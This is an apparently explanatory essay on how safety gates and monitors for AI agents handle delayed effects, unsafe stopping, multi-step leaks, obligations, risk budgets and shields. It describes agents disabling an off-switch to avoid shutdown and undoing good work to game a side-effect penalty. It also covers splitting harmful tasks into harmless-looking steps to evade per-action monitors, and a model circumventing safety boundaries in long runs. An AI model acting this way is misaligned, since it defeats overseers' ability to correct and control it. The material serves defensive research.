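The designer can write this set down in one line for a car, but this is much harder for an office or a conversation, where it's often unclear which variables matter. Ramnauth and colleagues observe that programmable guardrails for language models typically check individual inputs and outputs rather than enforcing a condition over a long interaction. By the result above, such a check is sufficient only if passing it means that a safe continuation exists.

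### Effects that arrive without another action

Some harm needs no further action from the agent, so the gate never receives a second request to block. Suppose that at three in the afternoon an agent cuts how long a mail archive keeps messages from 90 days to 7. In the next state, every message is still there and only that number has changed. At two in the morning, a cleanup program that has run every night for years deletes everything older than a week. Anyone could have changed the number back before then, so the agent's action didn't lead straight to a dead end, but nothing prompts the gate to check the archive again.

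Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects. Their impact measures reduce an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings more than its task requires. These measures are usually part of the agent's objective rather than a gate, but designing one also requires choosing what to compare an action with, and when.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare several baselines for measuring an agent's side effects. One baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. Measuring the present state against it can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a deviation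 for as long as it exists. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation.

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives a penalty for each change once, when it makes the change, so it has no reason to reverse it. But the comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the penalty is too small. By the time the vase breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted in that step, so the agent receives no penalty for the breakage.

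Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, show how large the error can be. Their method gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and computes for each one the highest score the agent could still attain. The penalty for action *a* in state *s* is

Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|,

where *Q*ᵢ is the attainable score for goal *i* after the action in question. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step in which the agent is switched on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch in the first step, the penalty is only 1. An agent that did nothing in the first step could still disable the switch in the second, so the two attainable scores are almost equal. Compared with an actual shutdown, the difference would be 1/(1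 − γ), where γ is the factor by which a point loses value for each step of delay. With the value of 0.996 that they used in their experiments, that comes to 250.

To fix this, the designer uses a model to simulate two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from the start. Comparing later states in the two futures reveals the delayed effect. In the off-switch example, the agent is running in the first future and shut down in the second.

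Turner and colleagues tested this on small grids, where an agent had to reach a goal without side effects. The version without rollouts avoided the side effect in four of the five tests but disabled its off-switch in the fifth. The version that simulated inaction up to the ninth step passed all five. The comparison is imperfect because the second version also had an exact model of the grid, while the first had to learn by trial and error. Still, their calculation predicts the first version's failure.

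Making the penalty heavier didn't help. Without rollouts, the agent left the switch alone only when the penalty's weight exceeded 1, and above that weight it no longer finished any task that ended when it reached the goal. Making a short-sighted check stricter may therefore eliminate useful behaviour before the check catches the delayed harm.

Designers must choose how long a rollout runs. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, and Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses whatever happens afterwards. *Low impact agency* (2023) makes the same criticism of any limited time window. In the mail example, an eight-hour rollout would reveal nothing, but a twelve-hour one would include the deletion.

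Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the two futures at every later step, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ each step. If the futures begin to differ by one unit after *m* steps and stay that way, the total difference is γᵐ. With γ at 0.99, a vase that breaks after two steps counts for 0.98, but one that breaks after 500 steps counts for less than 0.01. This is a poor rule for a gate that has to prevent a failure whenever it occurs, though it may be reasonable for a penalty that an agent weighs against its reward. The gate can test each state along the inaction path for failure, without weights. It can stop checking with certainty only when the world comes to rest or starts to repeat itself, as the spacecraft does after one orbit.

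### When stopping does the harm

Simulating continued inaction works well if inaction is safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that inaction is never safe for a car on a winding road, because the car would crash at the next bend.

When doing nothing is unsafe, a gate that compares an action with doing nothing becomes too lenient. Krakovna and colleagues note that if a car will crash unless the agent steers, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the gate instead requires that doing nothing be safe after the action, it becomes too strict and blocks everything, including the turn of the wheel that would take the car safely round the bend. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent may jump but the simulation doesn't let it prepare to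 land.

Blocking a safe manoeuvre partway through can also make it dangerous. A car turns across an oncoming lane at 5 m/s and needs 1.6 seconds to clear it. Another car approaches at 15 m/s and is 40 m away when the turn begins. If the first car completes the turn, the other is still 16 m away when the lane is clear. Suppose instead that the gate intervenes after half a second, when the other car is 32.5 m away, and brakes the first car to a stop across the lane. If the second driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², she needs 37.5 m to stop and hits the stationary car at about 7 m/s. The last clearly safe time to block the manoeuvre was when the turn was requested.

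Software can have stretches like this too. An agent might be reorganising a customer database that stores each full name in one field. It adds separate fields for first and last names, fills them in for half the customers, switches the company's website to the new fields, and then asks to fill in the rest. If the gate blocks this last request because it changes too many records at once, the website will show no name for half the customers. Every earlier request may have been harmless, and the rule that blocks the last one may be sensible in general, but applying it at that moment causes harm.

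The recursion for safe sets explains the error. It requires that some action lead to safety, but an action that the gate will refuse is of no use. The designer must therefore compute the safe set using only actions that the gate will allow or that the fallback can carry out. If the limit on changed records applies, switching the website to the new fields leads to a state with no permitted way out, so the gate should block the switch. A gate that enforces several rules separately can miss this dead end, even if each rule is sound.

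Where doing nothing is unsafe, the gate therefore needs a fallback action that keeps the system in the safe set. Before allowing a request, it must check that this fallback will still be available afterwards. For the car on a winding road, the fallback might be to follow the lane and slow down. For the database, it might be to switch the website back to the old field. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for their measure, but add that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on Turner and colleagues' penalty, compares each action with a designated baseline action, which need not be inaction.

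Handing over to a person also takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 50 m before anybody brakes. The gate would have to hand over at least 60 m before an obstacle to leave 10 m for braking, or slow the car down while it waits. In software, a person can sometimes resolve Aubin's crisis the other way, by enlarging the permitted region. For example, they could lift the limit on changed records for ten minutes, whereas a car's stopping distance can't be relaxed this way.

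### Can software just undo the action?

Defenders of checking one action at a time can reply that cars are a misleading model for software, because a file system, unlike a moving car, doesn't get closer to an accident while the gate runs its check. An agent can work on a copy, a database can cancel an unfinished transaction, and a deleted file can sit in a recycle bin for a month.

The reply is partly right. Suppose that the present state *s* and the next state *s′* are both non-failure states, and that one permitted action leads from *s′* back to *s* without a failure on the way. The two states then form a safe set, since the system could alternate between them forever. If every action can be undone in this way, and nothing changes except through the agent's actions, the agent can't reach a dead end, and a gate that only tests the next state for failure is sufficient.

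Those conditions fail in several common cases:

- **Other people have already reacted.** An agent can delete its copy of an email but not the recipient's memory of it. The same goes for a payment that the recipient has spent, or a price that a customer has accepted.
- **The undoing takes too long.** Restoring a large database from a backup may take six hours. If the failure to be prevented is an hour without service, the restoration doesn't prevent it.
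- **Undoing one change destroys others.** Restoring the noon copy of a shop's database at five o'clock removes the agent's mistake along with five hours of orders.
- **Nobody notices in time.** A recycle bin that empties after 30 days is no help against an error that comes to light in the annual accounts.

Working on a copy only postpones the decision until the agent transfers its work into the live system. If that transfer doesn't happen all at once, stopping partway through can be unsafe.

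Krakovna and colleagues show that requiring every action to be reversible is too strict and too crude. Such a rule would forbid an agent to make an omelette, because that means breaking eggs. In one of their test grids, an agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Even the sideways push is not strictly reversible, because after the agent pushes the box back, the agent itself stands in a different place. A penalty that checks only whether the earlier state can still be reached therefore rates both pushes as equally bad, and the agent took the short route that put the box in the corner.

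Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much an action closes off. For every state *x* the world could be in, let *R*(*s*; *x*) be how easily the agent can reach *x* from *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty for being in state *s* when the baseline state is *b* is the average over all *x* of

max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Pushing the box into the corner makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the measure penalizes this move more than pushing the box to the side. With this penalty, the agent took the longer, safer route. The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider feasible only for small grids. The measure also treats all lost possibilities alike unless someone assigns weights to them. Losing a thousand temporary files and losing the only copy of a contract both make some states unreachable,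 so someone has to specify which loss the gate should count as a failure.

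## When harm lies in the combination of steps: remembering the past or predicting the future

Even if the gate can still block a harmful action in time, it has to recognise that the action is harmful when the agent requests it (premise 3). This is difficult when each step looks ordinary and the harm comes from their combination.

For example, a user asks an office agent to put together a press kit for a new product. The agent does three things:

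1. It searches the company's drive and finds an internal file with the product's manufacturing costs.
2. It moves the file into a workspace folder named "Press kit".
3. It creates a public link to the folder.

Employees do each of these things every day. Together, the steps let anyone with the link read the manufacturing costs, which is the failure that the gate exists to prevent. Here is how four different gates would respond:

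| Gate | Find the file | Move it | Create the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | allows | allows | allows |
| Tracks confidential data | allows, marks the file as internal | allows, marks the folder too | blocks |
| Predicts later steps | blocks, if it forecasts the link | not reached | not reached |
| Receives the whole plan | rejects the plan before it starts, if the plan names the file | not reached | not reached |

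At step 3, the gate without memory receives a request to share a folder named "Press kit", with no mention of costs. The gate could open the folder and read the files, but a table of figures may show no sign of being internal, especially if employees could tell only from its previous folder. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for evaluating agents' tool calls, most guardrails in production check one call at a time.

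The tracking gate blocks the link because it has a record of where the file came from, so it doesn't need to predict what the agent will do.

As in the customer database example, a working check at the last step would stop every leak that the predicting gate stops. If the agent would never have requested the link, the predicting gate also blocks it wrongly. The gate's only advantage is that it blocks earlier. This can still be useful, because the agent doesn't waste time on a kit it can't publish, and the costs file stays where its owner expects it.

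The gate with the whole plan doesn't have to guess if the agent sticks to the plan. But the agent often can't write a complete plan in advance. Before it searches the drive, its plan may be only "find material on the product, collect it in a folder, share the folder". The gate could reject this plan, which would also block harmless press kits, or approve it on condition that the folder contains no internal files. To enforce that condition, the gate has to track the files while the agent works, so it needs a memory as well.

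### How a gate keeps track of confidential data

Security engineers call this approach information-flow control. The system labels data at the source, passes the labels on to whatever the data end up in, and checks those labels before the data go anywhere else. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, finds that recent defences increasingly treat safe tool use as an information-flow problem.

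*SPA* (2026) combines information-flow control with planning in advance, and labels data for both confidentiality and integrity. The confidentiality label restricts who may receive the data, and the integrity label records how far the data can be trusted. Text from an unknown website, for instance, can't then determine where the agent sends a payment.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a gate of this type called FlowSeal. When an agent reads something, FlowSeal runs the request, scans the result for protected records and adds any it finds to its memory. When the agent tries to write or share something, FlowSeal extracts the content and the destination. It allows content to go to trusted destinations and blocks it from untrusted ones. For destinations in neither group, it checks whether the content includes protected records that the destination isn't authorised to receive,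 using a separate language model where necessary. In one example, a blocked agent receives an error and replaces its entry with one that omits the sensitive details. The agent with the press kit could similarly remove the costs file and request the link again.

Labels can spread too far. If everything an agent writes after reading an internal file inherits the file's label, an agent that opens one such file in the morning may be unable to email any customer that afternoon. Labels can also get lost. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that copying is only one of the ways data spread through a language-model agent. The agent may also reword the data, let them influence a decision, or store them in memory for a later session. After reading about the manufacturing costs, it might write "we make a profit of about 60% on each unit" in the press release without copying a single figure.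 In 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, Cai and Wen's tracker for these cases found substantially more of the paths from source to destination than Fides, an earlier label-based system. But a tracker that has to judge meaning can make mistakes, so its guarantee is weaker than that of a tracker that follows exact copies.

### Security automata

Schneider gives the theory behind the tracking gate. The monitor runs a simple machine called a security automaton alongside the program. The automaton has a set of states, at least one starting state, and a rule that determines the next state when the program attempts a step. The monitor allows the step if the rule provides a next state, and otherwise halts the program before the step happens.

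Schneider's example is the policy "no Send after FileRead", which needs an automaton with two states. In the starting state, the program hasn't read a file and may do anything. Reading a file moves the automaton permanently to the second state, where the program may do anything except send.

The press kit needs a more precise policy, because the steps can come in a different order. If the folder already has a public link, moving the internal file into it is what causes the leak, and a gate that only checks new links would miss this. Three states cover both orders:

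| Present state of the folder | Add an internal file | Remove all internal files | Create a public link | Remove the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| private, no internal files | private, with internal files | no change | public, no internal files | no change |
| private, with internal files | no change | private, no internal files | **block** | no change |
| public, no internal files | **block** | no change | no change | private, no internal files |

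The automaton stores only which row applies. If the gate treats that row as part of the state of the world, a public folder with an internal file becomes an ordinary failure state, and the gate can prevent it by checking only the next state. The previous section's warning about dead ends doesn't apply here, because the gate can refuse either step without causing harm.

The policy depends on how well the gate defines each action. Schneider points out that "no Send after FileRead" works only if the definition of Send covers every way the program can send a message, and there may be many. For the press kit, "create a public link" has to cover every action that gives outsiders access to the folder.

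Schneider also explains why a monitor that uses only past steps can enforce only safety properties. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor can't allow a violation now and rely on a later step to correct it. The monitor also has to detect any violation after a finite number of steps, and it has to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.

This last condition rules out an exact ban on leaking information. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file about a possible merger and then writes to a supplier, "Tomorrow's meeting is cancelled." The message reveals something about the merger only if the agent cancelled because of what the file said. To check that, the monitor would need to compare the run with one in which the file said something else. Schneider suggests enforcing a stricter policy that implies the desired one, which can block some harmless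 messages.

A mechanism with information about future or alternative runs falls outside Schneider's class. He wrote in 2000 that such information makes a mechanism more powerful, but that how much more was "an open question". In the merger example, the gate would need to predict what the agent would have written after reading a different file, and a forecast of the agent's next message wouldn't help.

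### Monitors that hold back actions or add their own

Schneider's monitors can only allow a step or halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. An edit automaton can simulate the program's actions while holding them back, then release them all once they form an acceptable sequence. The monitor that Hempel and colleagues built defers effects in a similar way.

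In the press kit example, an edit automaton could hold back both the move and the link until the agent has removed the costs file. Its policy can allow a sequence that is unacceptable halfway through, as long as later steps correct it.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every "renewal property" that a computer can check on finite runs and that a program satisfies by doing nothing. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. For example, a policy may require any program that acts to eventually perform an audit. An edit automaton can enforce this policy by holding back all actions until the audit request arrives. If the request never arrives, none of the actions take effect, and the policy still holds.

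Their proof doesn't cover a policy such as "close everything you open". An agent might open link 1, open link 2, close link 1, open link 3, close link 2, and so on. It eventually closes every link, but at least one is always open. A monitor that waits for all the links to be closed would hold back the agent's actions forever, even though the agent is obeying the policy.

Like Hempel and colleagues' monitor, an edit automaton can't hold back an action when the agent needs a real reply to it. A time-dependent action may have a different effect if the monitor releases it later. The monitor may also lack the password or key it needs to insert an action. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, therefore rank actions by how much control the monitor has over them and work out which policies it can enforce.

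### What a gate cannot make an agent do

A gate that only blocks can stop an agent from publishing a file, but it can't make the agent take the file down again. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. A monitor also can't enforce a real-time deadline such as "no customer waits more than 60 seconds", because time keeps passing even if it halts the program. It can enforce "no customer waits more than 60 steps" by halting the program before step 61.

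Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, investigated how often agents fail in this way. They define an obligation as a safety-required action that the agent hasn't yet taken. For instance, an agent may use a secret key legitimately but not delete it afterwards. In a real run, an agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The new login worked, but the agent hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so an old cookie could still give access.

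They first analysed runs on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests the code an agent writes for both function and security. Among the runs that produced working code with the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. Some runs had both faults. The security tests failed 80.77% of the GLM-5.3 runs, so if every failure involved at least one of the two faults, about half of the runs were unsafe without any forbidden action. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned the fault labels, and the boundary between the two faults depends partly on wording. For example, someone else might describe the missing session check as the forbidden action of delivering insecure code.

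Feng and colleagues then tested whether models can identify unfulfilled obligations from the record of a finished run. Their benchmark contains 240 runs of coding agents, half with unfulfilled obligations and half without. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the annotations, and two experienced software engineers checked and corrected them. The best of 14 existing models found 48.97% of the unfulfilled obligations. No existing model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10.00% of the runs with unfulfilled obligations. The three existing guard models found at most 5.60% of the obligations.

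Models also found a smaller share of obligations when more actions followed the earliest one. On average, five models found 42.82% when at most four actions followed, but 25.48% when more than 16 did. So a model given the full record may still use it poorly. A gate might do better to write down each obligation when it arises, such as "delete the key", and cross it off when the agent has done it.

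Feng and colleagues trained their own model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic examples. It found 57.52% of the obligations and gave an exact list in 21.67% of the runs that had any. They also tested it as an adviser on 186 SusVibes tasks. When an agent first tried to finish a task, ObligationGuard listed what was still missing, and the agent could then continue working. This raised the share of tasks with working, secure code from 6.5% to 15.1%, while a general reminder to check for security problems raised it only to 8.1%. The share with working code, secure or not, hardly changed, at 27.4% without advice and 26.9% with it. Most tasks still ended without working, secure code, and all the evidence comes from programming.

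A gate can sometimes enforce an obligation by making it a condition of another action that the gate controls. For example, it can require the agent to request permission to finish the task, and refuse until the agent has deleted the key. This fails if the agent crashes before it tries to finish. A safer rule is to allow the action that creates the obligation only if something other than the agent will fulfil it. The gate could, for example, allow only public links that expire automatically after a week. This is the same remedy as the timer built into the water valve, and it requires the gate to consider at the start what will have to happen later.

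### Small risks that add up

Steps can also be dangerous in combination because each adds a little risk. If every step has a probability *p* of causing harm, given that no harm has happened so far, the probability of harm within *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 10% and 25 steps, as in the calculation by Bengio and colleagues quoted earlier, this comes to about 93%. To keep the total under 1% over 25 steps, *p* can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/25), or about 0.04%. To be 95% confident that a type of step has a risk below 0.04%, the gate's designer would need about 7,500 independent trials without harm.

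A fixed limit of 0.04% per step is also wasteful, because many steps carry almost no risk. A risk budget lets riskier steps use the allowance that safer steps leave unused. The designer sets a total *B* for the task. At each step *t*, the gate estimates *p*ₜ, the probability that the step will cause harm given everything that has happened so far. It allows the step only if *p*ₜ is no more than the remaining budget, and then subtracts *p*ₜ from that budget. With a budget of 1%, 24 routine steps at 0.01% each use 0.24%. The remaining 0.76% is enough for a step with a risk of 0.5%, which the fixed limit would have blocked.

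If the estimates are right and blocking is harmless, the probability of harm over the whole task is at most *B*. In every possible run, the *p*ₜ of the allowed steps add up to no more than *B*. The average of these sums over all runs equals the expected number of harmful steps, so that number is also at most *B*. The probability of at least one harmful step is at most that expected number. This holds even if the steps aren't independent and the agent chooses each one in response to earlier results.

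To apply the budget, the gate only needs to remember how much is left, but it has to look ahead to avoid stopping an agent partway through a job. With a total risk budget of 1%, for example, an agent might use 0.9% on the first half of a database change and then need a step with a 0.2% risk to complete it. The gate would refuse that step, leaving the database half changed. To avoid this, the gate has to reserve enough of the budget to finish or reverse the change before it lets the agent start.

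It's harder to divide the budget when nobody knows how long the task will be. With a budget of 1%, the gate could allow half for the first step, a quarter for the second, and so on. The total would never exceed the budget, but the allowance would fall to about 0.001% by the tenth step. Allowances that shrink with the square of the step number would fall more slowly, from 0.61% at the first step to 0.001% at about step 25. Any fixed series of allowances with a finite total has to shrink towards zero. If every useful step carries a risk of at least 0.001%, the budget allows at most 1,000 steps, however the gate divides it.

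Once the agent uses up its risk budget, it has to stop or somebody has to grant a new one. A new budget lets the agent keep working, but the total risk can then exceed the original limit. An agent that uses up a new 1% risk budget every day has about a 63% probability of causing harm within 100 days. The designer may accept that for small losses. For a loss that the company couldn't survive, it makes more sense to set one budget for everything that could cause it, across all tasks and agents.

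*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a shared budget to language-model agents. The system gives each step a risk score, based partly on written rules and partly on a language model's judgement, and subtracts the scores so far from the total budget. Before a step, it samples several possible outcomes and estimates their risk scores. It then compares the remaining budget with a weighted average of the worst outcomes' scores, giving the highest scores the most weight.

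A gate that uses the overall average can allow a step that rarely causes harm but causes severe harm when it does. Suppose a step causes no harm in 95% of cases and 10 units of harm in the other 5%. The overall average is 0.5 units, but the average over the worst tenth of cases is 5. If 3 units of the harm budget remain, a gate that uses the overall average allows the step, while one that uses the average over the worst tenth blocks it.

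Pan and colleagues tested their system against attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. They report that it reduced the attackers' success rate from 45.50% to 13.95% for an agent running on Llama 3 70B. For Qwen2 72B, the rate fell from 23.75% to 17.05%, only slightly below the 17.50% that a simpler defence achieved. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the shared budget, because the system also scores steps in its own way. And since the scores aren't probabilities, staying within the budget doesn't guarantee any particular probability of harm. Other guardrails, such as *DreamGuard* (2026), learn to score the risk accumulated over a run.

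### Monitoring long runs at OpenAI

An agent may also deliberately split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. A gate then has to consider the steps' combined effect, even if no single rule connects them.

OpenAI changed its monitoring for this reason after trying out a model that can work on a problem for very long periods. The company paused internal access after the model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough to track the intent behind a long run, so it added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.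 In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had restored limited internal access.

The monitor works from the record of past actions, but OpenAI wants it to answer a question about the future: "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" A monitor can answer that by inferring the likely purpose of the actions so far, without forecasting each step.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. The reruns didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, and OpenAI published no detection or false-alarm rates. When the post appeared, several weeks after access resumed, the company had observed no serious circumvention. It had also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, so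 the monitor may be only part of the reason.

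## Methods of looking ahead, and which later actions each assumes

A check that extends beyond the requested action needs an assumption about the actions that follow it. Designers can choose among five continuations:

- *Worst case*: the agent takes the most harmful action available.
- *Best case*: the agent takes the safest action available.
- *Ungated forecast*: the agent does what a model predicts it would do if nobody checked it.
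- *Gated forecast*: the agent does what a model predicts it will do when the gate checks its later requests too.
- *Fallback*: the agent chooses nothing more, and the gate's fallback takes over, for instance by stopping or braking.

Suppose an agent asks to download an upgrade for a company's order system, and the gate allows at most a 5% risk of losing orders. The download itself is harmless. The agent can then install the upgrade directly on the live system (*x*), which loses orders in 50% of cases, or try it on a copy first (*y*), which reduces the risk to 2%. Left alone, the agent picks *x* one time in five.

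| Continuation | What follows the download | Risk | Decision at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | *x* | 50% | block |
| Best case | *y* | 2% | allow |
| Ungated forecast | *x* one time in five, otherwise *y* | 11.6% | block |
| Gated forecast | the gate blocks *x*, and the agent turns to *y* | 2% | allow |
| Fallback | nothing, which is safe here | 0% | allow |

The ungated forecast is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%, so a gate that uses it blocks the download. If the gate had allowed the download, it would later have refused *x*, and the agent would have installed the upgrade by the safer route. Because the forecast leaves out that later check, the gate blocks a download that the check would have made safe.

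The gated forecast depends on how well the later check works. If the gate misses *x* in 10% of cases, the risk of the download rises from 2% to 2.96%, which is still acceptable. The risk exceeds 5% once the gate misses *x* more than about 31% of the time. The risk also rises if the agent repeats a refused request. If it asks for *x* up to ten times before it turns to *y*, and the gate has an independent 10% chance of missing each request, the risk is about 8.3% and the gate should block the download.

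The best case and the gated forecast are equal here only because *y* is the one action the gate would allow. If the agent could also choose an action with a 4% risk, the later check would allow it. The gated forecast would then rise to 4% if the agent preferred that action, while the best case would stay at 2%.

### One calculation for all five

A single recursion covers every continuation. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the probability of failure within *k* steps from state *s*. In a failure state it is always 1, and in every other state *V*₀ is 0. For a non-failure state and *k* ≥ 1, the risk of taking action *a* first is

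*Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*ₖ₋₁(*s′*),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The gate compares *Q*ₖ for the requested action with its limit. The continuation determines how the calculation gets from *Q*ₖ to *V*ₖ:

| Continuation | *V*ₖ(*s*) |
|---|---|
| Worst case | the largest *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) over all actions |
| Best case | the smallest *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) over all actions |
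| Ungated forecast | Σ π(*a* \| *s*) × *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*), where π is the agent's predicted choice |
| Gated forecast | the same sum, with the probabilities that remain after the gate's refusals |
| Fallback | *Q*ₖ(*s*, *b*), where *b* is the fallback's action in *s* |

In a task with a fixed last step, the gated forecast is not circular, even though the forecast and the gate's decisions depend on each other. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, so it settles each later decision before calculating the forecasts that depend on it.

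### Shields computed in advance

The water-tank shield of Alshiekh and colleagues combines two of these assumptions, the best case for the agent and the worst case for its surroundings. In their game, the surroundings move first in every round, and the agent must have a safe response to any move. The designer can use a coarse model of the surroundings, as long as it includes everything they might do.

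The best-case assumption is justified here because the shield blocks every action that leaves the safe set, so the agent can choose only among safe continuations. In the two designs by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Often no action is completely safe, so Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) compute probabilities of failure in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. In one of their examples, an autonomous taxi picks up passengers among other traffic, and a sensible requirement might limit the probability of a collision to 0.5%. Before the taxi starts, a program computes the best-case risk of every action in every state and stores it in a table. At run time, the shield only looks up the risk and compares it with a threshold.

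The threshold can be absolute or relative. An absolute rule allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed limit λ. Jansen and colleagues use a relative rule, which allows action *a* in state *s* if

δ × *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ the smallest *Q*(*s*, *a′*) over all actions *a′*,

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ at 1, the shield allows only the safest action. With δ at 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and with δ at 0 it allows everything. The two rules can give very different results:

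| Situation | Risks of the three available actions | Absolute, λ = 5% | Relative, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 0.1%, 0.3%, 4% | allows all three | allows only the first |
| Icy junction | 30%, 40%, 70% | allows none | allows the first two |

At the icy junction, the taxi must act, but the absolute rule permits no action. On the quiet road, the relative rule blocks an action with a risk of only 0.3%. If one action had no risk, the relative rule would block every action with any risk. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a compromise in which the shield can apply an absolute limit and, if no action meets it, allow only the safest one.

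Jansen and colleagues prove that their shield leaves the lowest attainable risk in every state unchanged, because it never blocks the safest action. The agent can therefore still follow the continuation that the calculation assumes, but it doesn't have to, and a relative rule with δ below 1 lets the risk grow. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 1%, but the agent takes one with a risk of 2%. That action leads to a state where the safest option has a risk of 2%, so the shield now allows actions with a risk of up to 4%. After five such choices, the agent faces a risk of 32%, although every choice passed the check. An absolute limit of 5% would have blocked the third choice.

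Könighofer and colleagues point out that the designer could instead assume the worst case, so that the shield blocks an action if any later behaviour of the agent could make the risk too high. This gives a stricter guarantee, but the risk calculation then includes later actions that the shield itself would block.

A table for every state can be enormous, so Jansen and colleagues leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. For example, whether the taxi has already collected a certain passenger matters for its earnings but not for collisions. With 30 pick-up points, leaving out this information alone cuts the number of states by a factor of about a billion (2³⁰). In their experiments, the remaining models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. They predict the other vehicles' movements by counting how often a vehicle takes each route when the taxi is in a given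 relative position, such as near and to the north. In tests with Pac-Man and with robots in a warehouse, agents with the shield caused fewer safety violations and performed better than agents without it.

Könighofer and colleagues, whose work builds on this shield, explain that it needs a finite horizon because, over an unlimited run, small risks often add up until a violation is certain whatever the agent does. The probability of a violation then no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Errors in the model can also add up over time. Even with a finite horizon, calculating everything beforehand is slow. For a horizon of 10 on a fairly large map, Jansen and colleagues' calculation took about six hours on an ordinary notebook computer.

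### Computing a shield while the agent works

Most of the states in such a table never occur. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute the shield during the run, and only for states that the agent might soon reach. They use the time between one decision and the next. A service robot in a corridor, for instance, has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. Their method works as follows:

1. When the robot enters a corridor, the program works out every situation that could exist when it reaches the next junction, with its probability. The robot's own position at that moment is known, but the other robots may have gone several ways.
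2. From each of these situations, the program follows all possible moves of the robot and the others for *h* more steps.
3. For every corridor that the robot could choose at the junction, the program computes the lowest attainable probability of a collision.
4. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the corridors whose risk is above the threshold.

If another robot makes a choice in the meantime, the program can update the risks, because that robot's route is no longer uncertain.

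One test of the method used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield looked 15 steps ahead and was meant to keep its snake from hitting the other snake or its own body. An agent trained with the shield, and still using it during the test, won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. During training, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision.

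The computing time grew exponentially with the horizon. Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 calculations for each of several horizons on one map:

| Horizon | Computing time |
|---|---|
| up to 17 steps | under 1 second, even in the worst case |
| 20 steps | under 1 second on average, about 3 seconds in the worst case |
| close to 30 steps | more than 10 seconds on average, minutes in the worst case |

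The length of the snakes made little difference, although longer snakes can occupy far more positions. The online method examines only the positions within reach, whereas a table made in advance would have to include them all. This saving disappears if the agent must make a decision at every step, because the number of possible futures becomes very large and there is almost no time to examine them. The method's computing time also has no upper limit, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can wait for the result.

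They recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two consecutive decisions. With a shorter horizon, the shield can't detect a collision at the far end of a corridor when the agent chooses that corridor, and the agent has no further choice until it gets there. The horizon also has to be long enough to keep the agent out of situations where every option is dangerous. The length needed depends on the setting, and a longer horizon prevents more violations but requires more computation.

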